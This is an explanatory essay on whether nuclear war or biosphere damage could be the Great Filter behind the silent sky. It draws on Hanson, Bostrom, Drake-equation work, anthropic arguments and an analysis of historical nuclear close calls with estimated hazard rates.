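# Nuclear War and Biosphere Damage as Candidates for the Great Filter

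## The Great Filter and the two present-day candidates

The Great Filter is whatever makes it extremely improbable that dead matter will give rise to life that spreads through space. The economist Robin Hanson used the term in *The Great Filter* (1998) to explain why astronomers have found no civilisation besides humanity. Many candidates for the filter lie in the distant past, such as the origin of life or the appearance of complex cells. Others lie in the present, because humanity gained the power to wreck itself before it could live anywhere but Earth. Hanson's own examples of such dangers were nuclear war and the ruin of the biosphere (the living systems, soils, waters and climate on which people depend). To make up a large part of the filter, either one would have to stop nearly every civilisation that reaches humanity's stage.

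### A silent sky and nine steps

The absence of any observed sign of civilisations beyond Earth is usually called the Great Silence, after *The Great Silence* (1983) by the physicist and novelist David Brin. Brin reasoned that if ships can cross between stars at speeds well below that of light, space-faring species or their machines ought to pervade the Galaxy. In Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life* (2014), he defined the Great Silence as the absence of signals or observable artefacts after fifty fruitless years of SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

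The silence is puzzling because crossing the Galaxy would take little time by cosmic standards. In *Where Are They?* (2008), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered probes that land on a planet or moon, mine it and build copies of themselves. At a tenth of the speed of light, such probes could reach every planet in the Galaxy within a couple of million years, and at a hundredth, within about twenty million. Some planets are billions of years older than Earth, so even a single expanding civilisation would have had time to spread across the Galaxy. Hanson expected settlers to leave marks by turning asteroids into orbiting solar collectors, or even by taking stars apart, but lifeless physics explains the observed stars and galaxies very well.

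Some critics object that the search has barely begun, so finding nothing means little. Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) reply in *The Great Filter* that settlement on a galactic scale would be easy to see by now. The objection weakens conclusions about faint radio signals much more than conclusions about expansion.

Hanson broke the route from a star system to that kind of expansion into nine steps, and warned that the list was incomplete:

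1. a suitable star system, with organic chemistry
2. something that reproduces, such as the molecule RNA
3. simple single-celled life
4. complex single-celled life
5. sexual reproduction
6. multicellular life
7. tool-using animals with big brains
8. humanity's present stage
9. an explosion of colonisation

Humanity is at step eight because it has completed every step up to and including a technological society, which *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) describes as one with advanced tools, industry and communication, but it has no self-sustaining settlement off Earth. Hanson thought the gap between steps eight and nine was modest. In his view, slow interstellar ships would already be nearly feasible for a rich enough society, and humanity's descendants had a better than one in a thousand chance of reaching step nine within a million years. Nuclear war and biosphere damage matter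 to the argument because they could happen before humanity reaches step nine.

### Early and late filters

A late filter is a part of the Great Filter that lies at or after humanity's present stage, and an early filter is a part that lies before it. The Great Filter may include both, and Wilman and colleagues allow for the two to be comparably difficult.

Easy steps in the past are bad news because they suggest that the steps ahead are harder. The chance that a given star system ends in visible expansion is the product of the chances of all the steps. The fact that we see no such expansion limits how large that product can be, but not how it divides among the steps. Suppose, for illustration, that the product is one in 10²², roughly one over the number of stars in the observable universe. If the steps already behind humanity have a combined chance of one in 10²⁰, the step ahead has a pass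 probability (the share of civilisations at a stage that get through it) of one in a hundred. If biologists then discover that the earlier steps were much easier, with a combined chance of one in 10¹², the pass probability for the step ahead drops to one in ten billion, even though nothing about humanity's weapons or forests has changed.

This is why Bostrom hoped that Mars would turn out to be sterile. If life had arisen there independently, it would mean that life starts easily, which would raise the probability that the filter lies ahead of us. A fossil fish would be worse news than a fossil microbe, because it would make more of the past steps unlikely to be the filter.

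Earth's history is a poor guide to which steps were hard, because it is a history in which every step succeeded. Hanson illustrated this with a burglar who has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, so the burglar nearly always fails. In the rare hours when all five open, the 10-hour and 100-hour locks each take about 0.24 hours on average, even though one is ten times harder than the other. Similarly, the time life took to reach each stage on Earth is weak evidence of how often life elsewhere gets stuck there.

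### What L measures

Discussions of the silence often use an equation that the astronomer Frank Drake devised to estimate how many civilisations in the Galaxy astronomers could detect. *Longevity is the key factor in the search for technosignatures* (2021) gives a short form, N = ΓL, where N is that number, Γ is the rate at which communicating civilisations appear, and L is the average time each stays detectable. If one appears every thousand years and stays detectable for ten thousand, about ten are detectable at any moment.

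*Galactic-scale macro-engineering* (2014) traces how the meaning of L shifted from a civilisation's lifespan to the length of time it releases detectable signals. Earth is growing quieter as a radio source, and only some beacons and radars are likely to stay detectable from afar. A civilisation could therefore last a very long time and still have a small L. This is a case of detectability loss, in which signals become too weak for distant observers, whether or not anyone survives. L could also exceed a civilisation's lifespan, because machines or structures may outlast their builders. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) adds civilisations that collapse and recover, which would fall silent at intervals, so a galaxy full of them would still look mostly empty.

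A short L is therefore poor evidence that civilisations destroy themselves. Loss of detectability also doesn't explain why nobody has filled the Galaxy, since a society that has stopped emitting detectable radio signals can still build ships. Hanson noticed that the usual formulation also assumes that a civilisation which disappears never comes back, and this assumption matters a great deal to the question of the filter.

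### Four outcomes that people confuse

"Destroying civilisation" can mean at least four things, and only some of them amount to failing to pass a filter.

| Outcome | What remains | Fails to pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass death | Far fewer people, with industrial society still working somewhere | No |
| Collapse | Survivors without the institutions, technology and population that sustain an industrial society | No, if their descendants rebuild |
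| Unrecoverable collapse | Survivors, but no industrial civilisation ever again | Yes |
| Extinction | Nobody | Yes |

A social collapse could act as a filter only if it were so severe that nobody could "rise from the ashes and try again", as Hanson put it. Bostrom pointed out that a collapse which delays a space-faring civilisation by a few hundred or a few thousand years cannot explain why we see no others, since a species on an older planet could fail a thousand times and still have arrived hundreds of millions of years ago. Under Hanson's model of evolutionary steps, Earth will stay fit for complex life for roughly 300 million more years, and a dark age of ten thousand years would use up one part in thirty thousand of that.

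The death toll alone is not enough to determine whether a war would be part of the Great Filter. A war that killed nine people in ten would be by far the worst event in human history, but it would leave about as many people alive as lived in the eighteenth century. Whether it was part of the filter would depend on what the survivors' descendants managed to do.

Existential catastrophe includes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects. Survival alone is not enough to pass the Great Filter. Hanson put a permanent ban on colonisation in the same category as self-destruction because both would prevent a civilisation from reaching step nine.

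Bostrom further required that a filter destroy virtually all sufficiently advanced civilisations, so a danger that is quite likely to destroy humanity may still be a poor filter. Asteroids fail this test because some civilisations would be lucky and go on to settle the universe. A technology that every advanced society discovers, and that nearly always ruins its discoverer, would pass.

### Hazard rates and survival

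Estimates of these dangers usually come as a chance per year, while a filter is a matter of who is left at the end. The hazard rate, written h, is the probability per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The survival function S(t) is the probability that it still has not happened after t years. In a short interval dt the chance of escaping the event is 1 − h dt, so S(t + dt) = S(t)(1 − h dt). When h stays constant, this gives

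S(t) = exp(−ht).

With a hazard of 1% a year, the chance of surviving 100 years is S(100) = exp(−1), or about 37%. For a thousand years it is exp(−10), or about one in 22,000. The same mathematics applies to Hanson's evolutionary steps, except that the event is a success instead of a disaster. The chance of completing a step within time t is 1 − exp(−ft), where f is the rate of success.

If the yearly hazard h is constant, however small, every civilisation eventually suffers the event, so the length of exposure matters as much as the rate. But some civilisations may never suffer it if h falls over time. For example, if h starts at 1% a year and shrinks continuously by 2% a year, the total hazard over all time is 0.5, and about 61% of civilisations never suffer the event. Extending today's yearly risk over ten thousand years therefore assumes that no civilisation ever learns to manage it.

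The chance of failing to pass the filter is also lower than the chance of nuclear war, unless every war ends in extinction or unrecoverable collapse. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year and one war in a hundred ends that way. The chance of failing is then 0.01% a year, and about 90% of civilisations survive a thousand years.

### The two candidates

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, of which about 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use. Some 4,012 were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and just over half of these, between 2,100 and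 2,200, were on high alert. Russia and the United States own nearly 86% of all warheads. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, so the total has since fallen by more than four fifths. This matters for the filter because Bostrom, in listing nuclear war among the existential risks, specified stockpiles much greater than those of 2008. The decline may be ending, however. In *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), SIPRI expects new deployments to overtake dismantling in the coming years, and New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. In November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders declared that a nuclear war must never be fought, but they announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi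 and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Biosphere damage is human harm to climate, ecosystems, soils, water and ocean chemistry on a planetary scale. It includes greenhouse warming, the loss of species and forests, the erosion of farmland, the draining of aquifers, and ocean acidification from absorbed carbon dioxide. It has no single moment of onset, and a constant hazard rate describes it poorly because the risk in any year depends on what earlier generations have done. Growth itself could be the underlying problem. Wilman and colleagues cite a projection in which energy use growing by 2.6% a year begins to heat the planet directly by 2250, though a stable population with constant energy use per person would avoid this. *On Bayesian inference considerations and other issues concerning Drake's equation of Astrosociobiology* (2025) reports a stronger argument,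 from the second law of thermodynamics, that a technological society inevitably undermines the habitability of its own planet, but it allows that development might follow more sustainable paths.

Hanson argued that a devastating war would probably have to happen before people had spread across the solar system, and an ecological failure before minds could exist without biological bodies. A civilisation that survived both periods would no longer face these two dangers, though it might face others.

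Those who suspect that nuclear war or biosphere damage is a late filter start from the absence of visible alien civilizations. If life and intelligence arise easily, something must stop almost all intelligent species afterwards, and weapons and industrial growth are dangers that any technological species might bring on itself. In that case, Hanson concluded, at least one of the familiar disaster scenarios is much more probable than it looks.

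Their opponents start from the dangers and estimate the odds that a civilisation survives them. They argue that wars and ecological failures tend to leave survivors, who have a very long time to rebuild, and that if even a modest share of civilisations survive a danger, it cannot explain an empty universe. Hanson also leaned this way, expecting most of the filter to lie in the biological steps. He thought it possible but unlikely that only one in a million worlds at humanity's stage escapes nuclear or ecological ruin, and even that rate would leave most of the filter unexplained.

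## What a silent sky implies about dangers ahead

Hanson looked for most of the filter in the biological past. Since the first searches for alien radio signals, many astronomers had looked to the future instead, and one of their explanations for the silence was that technological societies do not last.

### From von Hoerner to Sagan and Newman

*The Rise and Fall of Civilizations* (2015) is a history of thinking about L, the lifetime of a signalling civilisation. It argues that the question of how long such a civilisation lasts depended on a series of philosophical, scientific and technical discoveries and could not have arisen before the end of the nineteenth century.

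In a 1961 article in Science, as TIME reported, the German astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner suggested that planets fit for life might be fairly common, but that an advanced society might flourish for only a few thousand years, so two would rarely overlap. There might be ten such societies within 1,000 light-years of Earth. He supposed that science grows out of a fight for supremacy, which could end in war, and a desire for an easy life, which could end in physical or mental decline. Some worlds would lose all life, while others would lose only its higher forms, and new civilisations might evolve from whatever remained. The usual Drake equation leaves out such second attempts. Elsewhere, von Hoerner suggested that a civilisation might also fall silent without dying out, because science and technology might be a passing interest that other pursuits would replace.

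The Soviet astronomer Iosif Shklovskii and the American astronomer Carl Sagan took self-destruction just as seriously in *Intelligent Life in the Universe* (1966), but reached a more optimistic estimate. They thought many civilisations might destroy themselves soon after learning to send signals, while the rest could last for geological ages. The average lifetime then depends almost wholly on the survivors. If 99 civilisations in a hundred last a century and one lasts a billion years, the average is ten million years. With one new civilisation every thousand years, about 10,000 would be detectable at any moment, even though nearly all civilisations fail early.

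The physicist Frank Tipler argued that no older civilisations exist, because their self-copying probes would have reached the Solar System by now. By 1983 Sagan and the astronomer William Newman had replied that surviving civilisations would not want to spread. As Hanson quotes them, a civilisation either destroys itself with nuclear weapons or learns to live with others "in mutual respect", and this change must reach every individual "with very high precision". On this view, nuclear weapons explain the silence by destroying violent civilisations and leading the rest to give up expansion.

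Hanson thought the idea that peaceable civilisations would stay at home was closer to wishful thinking than to social science. He knew of no evidence that peaceable groups colonise less than equally powerful aggressive ones. He also expected the urge to expand to return after any one-time crisis, since groups that spread end up outnumbering those that don't.

### Why the danger might come at this stage

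A civilisation becomes detectable at about the same time as it becomes able to destroy itself, because both depend on the same physics and industry. On Earth, engineers first picked up radio waves from space in the early 1930s, chemists split uranium in 1938, the United States dropped two atomic bombs in 1945, and Frank Drake first listened for alien signals in 1960. If that timing is typical, a civilisation that others could hear gains the ability to destroy itself within a generation or so.

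For the Great Filter, the time between a species acquiring nuclear weapons and settling beyond its home planet matters more than when it develops radio. Humanity has been in this period for about eight decades. Settling elsewhere may not remove the danger. Stevens, Forgan and O'Malley James (2015) point out in *Observational Signatures of Self-Destructive Civilisations* that a space-faring society would command far more destructive energy than nuclear weapons release, for instance by redirecting asteroids. These facts give good reason to think that nearly every technological species risks destroying itself, but they do not show how many do.

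The case that most civilisations succumb usually rests on inherited behaviour. The palaeontologist Olev Vinn argued in 2024 that behaviours such as aggression, which evolution favoured long before cities existed, may be incompatible with civilisation, and that this could help explain the silence. Weapons can change within a decade, while instincts change over thousands of generations. In another essay, Vinn notes that searches for alien technology assume civilisations stay technological long enough to be detected.

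Von Hoerner (1975) argued in *Population Explosion and Interstellar Expansion* that growing groups had always solved their problems externally, for example by emigrating, until the planet filled up and suddenly left them only internal solutions. He expected emerging civilisations in general to face overpopulation, self-destruction and genetic degeneration, because all three arise "in such a natural, predictable way".

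Von Hoerner fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures, and it reached infinity in 2026. An earlier paper by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had named the day, 13 November. Von Hoerner did not expect infinitely many people, but he seriously predicted some drastic change within a few decades. 13 November 2026 has passed with a little over eight billion people alive, and the population now grows at less than half the 1972 rate of 2% a year, largely because families had fewer children. He also calculated that waste heat would become dangerous once energy use reached 317 times its level at the time, which would take 82 years at 7% annual growth. Energy use has grown roughly threefold since then, while growth of 7% a year would have meant nearly fortyfold. Both trends looked like laws of growth for any successful species, but growth in both slowed within two generations.

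The same doubt applies to broader claims about intelligence. Many Worlds' *Do Intelligent Civilizations Across the Galaxies Self Destruct?* (2017) describes the view that intelligence comes with an instinct for unsustainable expansion and unintended self-destruction, and reports that the planetary scientist David Grinspoon rejects it. The philosopher Kent Peacock defends a milder version in *Fermi and Lotka* (2018). He argues that all organisms tend to foul their nests or overshoot their resources under certain circumstances, so these tendencies are unlikely to be peculiar to humans. But he adds that symbiosis sometimes offsets them, and that any species that becomes noticeable across the Galaxy must have found a way around them.

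### How silence changes the odds

Hanson warned that easy steps in the past point to hard ones ahead. Biologists had plausible accounts of how each step up to humanity could happen without great luck, and technologists had plausible accounts of how humanity's descendants could settle the stars. The silent sky means that at least one group is wrong. Hanson concluded that, to the extent the past steps were easy, "our future failure to explode is almost certain", where "explode" means expand outward.

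He suggested that if an empty sky means nuclear war or ecological collapse is likelier than it looks, people might protect ecosystems even if that slowed economic growth substantially. They might also give higher priority to sealed habitats like Biosphere 2, where some people could survive a disaster.

How far silence should shift anyone's view depends on how many civilisations have already had their chance. Suppose that N others reached humanity's stage long enough ago for us to see the results, and that each passed with probability s, independently of the rest. The chance that none passed is

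P(silence) = (1 − s)^N.

| Pass probability s | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.35 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.00004 | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.37 | practically 0 |
| One in a million | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Suppose N civilisations have reached our stage, and each independently has a probability s of surviving and becoming visible to us. If N is a thousand, a silent sky is about 8,500 times more probable when s is 0.1% than when it is 1%. As a rule of thumb, if the sky is silent, s is unlikely to be much larger than 1/N. If N is only ten, silence barely distinguishes 1% from 0.1%, and humanity's chance could be either.

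Hanson counted about nine hard biological steps, then added the chance of getting the right kind of planet and star at the beginning and the chance of not destroying ourselves soon at the end. If each of these eleven steps cut the number of candidates by an average factor of 100, the total cut would be 10²², enough to empty a universe of about 10²¹ stars. For a biological step, a factor of 100 corresponds to an expected wait of thirty billion years, whereas a hard step typically took about 0.3 billion years on Earth. The first ten steps would leave only about ten civilisations at humanity's stage in the whole observable universe, so a silent sky would be unsurprising if each had a 1% chance of not soon destroying itself.

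By this count, a 1% chance of survival accounts for only two of the filter's 22 powers of ten. Hanson's extreme case, in which one world in a million survives, accounts for six, leaving sixteen to biology and astronomy.

### How reliable the danger would have to be

Unless biology already makes civilisations rare, war or ecological ruin would have to stop nearly all of them to explain the silence. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander raised this objection in *Don't Fear the Filter* (2014), and it also follows from Bostrom's requirement that a filter stop virtually every advanced civilisation. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that even if 99% of civilisations annihilated themselves, this would do little to resolve the puzzle. Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and Schwieterman note in *Observational Constraints on the Great Filter* (2020) that any barrier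 to settling the Galaxy must apply in every planetary system, because a single exception would leave a visibly settled galaxy.

Variety among species makes it harder for a late filter to explain the silence. Suppose that one species in a thousand is unusually placid, or unites under one government before it discovers fission, and that such species get through half the time. Then s, the share of civilisations that get through, is at least one in 2,000, however violent all the others are. Among 100,000 civilisations, the chance that none gets through is about 2 in 10²². A late filter therefore has to stop the luckiest and most prudent species as well as the typical one. It also has to stop civilisations that rebuild after a collapse. In 1964 the astronomer Fred Hoyle doubted that rebuilding would be possible on Earth because, as Centauri Dreams quotes him, the first civilisation would have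 used up the coal, the oil and the best ores.

Brian Lacki (2016), in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, adds a historical reason to doubt that nuclear war is the Great Filter. The nuclear standoff of the Cold War may not have been inevitable even on Earth. Physicists discovered fission on the eve of a world war, and that war produced two hostile alliances. A species that discovered fission in a more peaceful time would face the same physics but different politics. Its odds of survival might be better or worse than ours, but a Great Filter would have to stop nearly every species despite such differences.

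But Lacki also gives the best case that the odds of survival could be tiny. Humanity may have come through the Cold War only because a few people made unlikely decisions. Since we can look back only on histories that we survived, we would remember those decisions even if civilisation ended in virtually all other histories. Nuclear war also needn't be the only danger, and no single crisis has to be unusually deadly. If a civilisation must survive 70 independent crises, with a one-half chance of surviving each, its chance of surviving them all is less than one in 10²¹.

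The weak point here is the assumption that crises are independent, as Lacki recognised. Crises may share a cause, such as scarcity, so a society that solves one may be much of the way to solving the next. People can also foresee crises, whereas natural evolution involves no foresight.

Peacock knows of no single danger lethal enough to stop life almost everywhere, so he attributes the silence to many threats combined. He proposes that the number of species surviving n threats falls as an inverse power of n, by analogy with Lotka's law, which describes how few scientists publish many papers. With the constants he quotes for scientific papers, an exponent of 2 and a factor of 0.6, about one species in 8,000 survives 70 threats. Reducing 10²² candidates to one would take nearly 80 billion threats. Under a power law, species that have survived more threats are more likely to survive later ones,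 so the population is very hard to wipe out.

The reliability objection does not apply to a late filter that is physically impossible to pass, because no civilization gets through and s is zero. A prohibitive barrier to interstellar travel would be one example. Nuclear war is not such a filter, because fission gives a species the means to destroy itself but does not force it to do so.

### Grace's argument from our own existence

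In her 2010 thesis, *Anthropic Reasoning in the Great Filter*, Katja Grace reached a pessimistic conclusion without any evidence about weapons or ecosystems. Anthropic reasoning draws inferences from the fact that we exist as observers. One of its rules, the self-indication assumption, favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in our situation they predict.

Two universes of equal size could both be silent for different reasons. In the first, the early steps are so hard that only one civilisation reaches humanity's stage. In the second, a million reach it and something then stops them all. If both looked equally plausible beforehand, the self-indication assumption makes the second a million times more probable, because it has a million times as many places in which we might find ourselves. The filter would then almost certainly lie ahead of us.

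The usual reply is to criticize the rule. Philosophers illustrate its oddity with a "presumptuous philosopher" who, without looking through a telescope, is sure the universe is enormous merely because an enormous universe would contain more observers. Lacki objects that the rule lowers the probability of sensible hypotheses by factors of billions, so that no actual evidence could make them credible again.

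Under a rival rule, the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random member of some class of observers who actually exist. If the class contains only observers at humanity's stage, our situation is equally likely in both universes and the argument fails. If the class also contains everyone who will ever live, there is a different reason for pessimism. A society spread over billions of stars would contain many trillions of people, so it would be surprising to find ourselves among the first. Lacki reports that Joshua Knobe and colleagues extended this reasoning and concluded that only a negligible share of technological societies can ever spread between the stars. He answers that the earliest humans could have reasoned the same way and would plainly have been wrong.

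People who accept Grace's rule should worry more about the future, but the rule gives them no particular reason to worry about nuclear war. Any obstacle that stopped many civilisations at our stage would explain the silent sky equally well, including one that kept them alive but at home.

### Replacing best guesses with ranges

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord questioned whether the silence needs an explanation. They argued that the puzzle comes from multiplying single best guesses as if each were certain.

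"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy model to show how uncertainty makes an empty galaxy more likely. In the model, the chance that intelligence arises at a star is the product of nine factors, each known only to lie between 0 and 0.2. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each factor gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, this predicts 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if a computer repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy comes out empty in 21% of cases, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

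"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses the Drake equation to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy in two ways. The first recombines published estimates of each factor at random. The average result is 53 million civilisations, but 30% of the combinations give fewer than one. The second uses the paper's own range for each factor. The widest is for the origin of life, with a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten, because nobody knows how complex the first self-copying chemistry had to be. That range is centred on one origin per habitable planet, which is a generous choice. The second calculation gives an average of 27 million civilisations and a median of 0.32, with a 52% probability that we are alone in the Galaxy and a 38% probability that we are alone in the observable universe.

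Sandberg and colleagues then updated their ranges using several kinds of negative evidence, from failed searches of nearby stars to the absence of any settlement of the Galaxy. The probability that we are alone in the Galaxy rose to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on the evidence they used. The typical chance that life arises on a planet fell by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, while the typical lifetime of a civilisation fell by a factor of about two at most. They therefore argued that the silence does not justify pessimism about human survival, and that the improbable step more likely lies in the past.

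When several factors could explain a silent sky, the silence mostly changes our estimate of the least certain one. Suppose there are even odds that either a thousand civilisations or none have reached our stage. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a pessimistic view being right, in which each civilisation has a one in ten thousand chance of going on to become detectable, and a 90% chance that the figure is one in ten. Silence nearly rules out a thousand civilisations with the better odds. But it raises the probability of the pessimistic view only from 10% to about 17%, because we would also see a silent sky if no civilisations had reached our stage. If we had been certain that a thousand had, the same silence would have made the pessimistic view almost certain.

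This answers Hanson's inference only for people as unsure about biology as Sandberg and colleagues were. They say the conclusion could change if uncertainty about the past steps shrank to less than seven powers of ten, or if the share of intelligent species that become detectable were radically uncertain. They let that share vary only between 1% and 100%, while Lacki would allow it to be astronomically small, for the same reason he allows the chance of intelligence to be. Someone who accepts Grace's rule would also object, since it gives extra weight to universes where life starts easily. Still, an empty sky is weak evidence of danger for anyone who doubts that life is common and does not accept Grace's rule.

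### Observations that could locate the filter

If the inference depends on how common life is, then telescopes could strengthen or weaken it. Haqq-Misra and colleagues worked out how many planets astronomers would need to examine for biosignatures, such as oxygen and methane together in an atmosphere, and for technosignatures, such as industrial gases or waste heat. If a fraction η of planets has some feature, the number needed to constrain η with confidence c is

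N = log(1 − c) / log(1 − η).

A survey of about 60 habitable planets that found no biosignatures would show, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of such planets have life. The largest telescope concept NASA was then considering could have surveyed roughly that many. If all 60 had life but none showed technology, the same limit would apply to the share of inhabited planets with detectable technology.

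The second result would be direct but weak evidence about a late filter. A limit of 5% is far looser than one in a million, which by the same formula would require a sample of about three million inhabited planets. Finding life without technology would also leave open whether intelligence had never evolved there or had evolved and died out. Haqq-Misra and colleagues say only that the filter would then be near, either in our recent evolutionary past or in our immediate future. They also allow that advanced civilisations might blend into their environments too well for us to recognise them.

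Haqq-Misra and colleagues also disagree with Hanson about what finding many living technological civilisations would mean. They would celebrate, because others would have survived the dangers humanity faces now. Hanson considered alien signals bad news, because the rest of the filter would have to lie beyond the senders' stage. The two views concern different outcomes, survival and expansion into space. Many long-lived technological planets would be strong evidence that neither nuclear war nor biosphere damage stops nearly everyone, and equally strong evidence that something keeps survivors from spreading. Haqq-Misra and colleagues mention that interstellar travel may be impossible, in which case humanity might live for a very long time around one star.

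Ruins would be more direct evidence. Stevens and colleagues estimated how long the traces of different self-inflicted disasters would last:

| Disaster | Years during which traces might be detectable |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0–5 |
| Engineered pandemic | 1–30 |
| Pollution of the planet's atmosphere | 10–100,000 |

Nuclear war would be very hard to detect from another star system. The gamma-ray flash from setting off the world's whole arsenal would look about as bright as a known, fairly close gamma-ray burst only to an observer eight times as far away as the Sun is from Earth. To be visible from another star system, the explosions would have to release at least a billion times more energy. Fallout could make the upper air glow green for a few years, but one study's estimate of the glow is based on an arithmetic error. It spreads about 6,000 megatonnes over the planet's land and gets one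 25-kilotonne weapon per square kilometre, when the correct figure is about 40 tonnes. The real fallout would be several hundred times thinner, and the glow probably fainter. Smoke and dust would also hide much of the glow, and an asteroid impact could produce a similar haze. The study concluded that astronomers would need to see several independent signs in quick succession.

The short duration of a nuclear war's visible effects matters even more than their faintness. If a thousand civilisations in the Galaxy had destroyed themselves by nuclear war at random moments over the past ten billion years, the chance that any of the wars would be visible today would be about one in two million, even with perfect telescopes. Astronomers' failure to see nuclear wars is therefore almost no evidence about how often they happen.

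Biosphere damage could leave a longer record. Stevens and colleagues excluded ecological collapse itself, because it can happen on a planet without intelligent life. But chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, indicate industry. Some break down within decades and others last for many thousands of years. An atmosphere with only the long-lived kinds could belong to a planet whose industry had died, or to one whose inhabitants had stopped making CFCs. Earth is heading toward such an atmosphere because governments agreed to phase out CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

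## Close calls and the yearly probability of nuclear war

Estimates of the danger of nuclear war have to come from Earth, the only planet with a known nuclear history. No state has attacked another with nuclear weapons since August 1945. To get a yearly probability from that record, analysts have to decide how much weight to give 81 years without a nuclear attack and how close the most dangerous moments in that period came to nuclear war.

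### What 81 quiet years allow

The simplest estimate of the yearly probability uses Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has happened k times in n trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next trial at (k + 1)/(n + 2). If each of the 81 years since 1945 counts as a trial, and none had a nuclear war, the chance for the coming year is 1/83, or about 1.2%.

The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every yearly chance from 0% to 100% was equally plausible. Eighty-one years without nuclear war make high values very unlikely but leave a wide range. The true figure has a one in twenty chance of being above 3.6% a year and the same chance of being below 0.06%. Someone who initially thought war improbable would get lower figures.

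That range matters for the Great Filter because the average yearly probability is a poor guide to long-run survival. If the yearly chance were exactly 1/83, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for a thousand years would be about 1 in 180,000. Under Laplace's rule, which treats the yearly chance as uncertain, it is 82 in 1,082, or 7.6%, because the true yearly chance may be very low.

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, doubt that the frequency of past wars is much use for estimating the yearly probability. If the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki counts as a nuclear war, there had been one in 72 years when they wrote. But in 1945 the United States had the only nuclear weapons and did not have to fear retaliation, so that war may be a poor guide to later ones. The danger also rises and falls with international politics. And several incidents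 might have ended in war if they had gone a little differently, which suggests a higher rate than the count of wars alone.

### Five close calls

Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents, including the 1945 bombings. Five of the best known happened between 1962 and 1995.

In October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba. The United States blockaded the island and raised its alert to DEFCON 2, one step below the highest level. After a bear intruded on a base in Minnesota, a faulty alarm at an airfield in Wisconsin sent nuclear-armed aircraft towards the runway instead of warning of an intruder. Two days later, near Cuba, the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine had been out of touch with Moscow for two days, and its captain ordered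 the crew to ready the torpedo. By one account the second captain, Vasili Arkhipov, vetoed a launch. The submarine's communications officer later agreed that Arkhipov had calmed the captain, but thought the crew had never been close to firing deliberately.

On 9 November 1979 a technician loaded a training tape into an operational computer at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, and its computers showed a major Soviet attack. Missile crews went on high alert and bombers prepared to take off, but radar and satellites showed no attack, and officials ended their emergency conference after six minutes.

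On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite indicated that a missile was on its way from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought it was a false alarm and did not report it to his superiors. The satellite had in fact picked up sunlight reflected off clouds. That November, NATO rehearsed a nuclear attack in an exercise called Able Archer 83, while Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. The Soviet Union moved leaders to a bunker and put nuclear bombers on runway alert. Historians still do not know how close it came to attacking.

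On 25 January 1995 Russian radar detected a rocket off northern Norway. It flew like a submarine-launched missile of the kind that might blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Russian nuclear forces went on full alert, and President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the suitcase used to authorise a launch. The rocket was a scientific one that Norway had announced in advance, but nobody had told the radar operators.

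Some of these incidents are stronger evidence of danger than others. In 1979 and 1995, a second warning system served its purpose by contradicting the first, but in 1983 much depended on one officer's hunch. Baum and colleagues contrast a 2014 study that found many incidents came quite close to nuclear war with a 2017 study that found none had since 1945. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* describes a similar dispute over whether the mishaps of the Cuban crisis are a sound basis for estimating the risk.

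### From incidents to a hazard rate

*When Communication Enables Catastrophe* (Alfano, 2026) uses close calls to estimate a hazard rate for nuclear war, and from that rate a lifespan for civilisations. Its catalogue includes only incidents between 1945 and 2020 that involved nuclear forces on heightened alert, a false warning from an early-warning system, or an explicit nuclear threat by a leader during a crisis. It leaves out incidents known only from one journalist or from memoirs without supporting documents.

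Eight incidents qualified. Seven fell in the 41 years from 1950 to 1991: American threats in the Korean War, the Suez crisis of 1956, the Cuban crisis, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, the NORAD alarm, the Petrov incident and Able Archer. The eighth was the Norwegian rocket. The hazard rate is then

h = N/(aT) × p,

where N is the number of known incidents, T is the number of years, a is the share of all incidents that historians know about, and p is the chance that an incident escalates to a nuclear exchange. Dividing by a corrects for secrecy. If historians know of only half, then seven known incidents stand for fourteen real ones.

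In Alfano's moderate case, a is 0.5 and p is 1.1%, so

h = 7/(0.5 × 41) × 0.011 ≈ 0.0038 a year.

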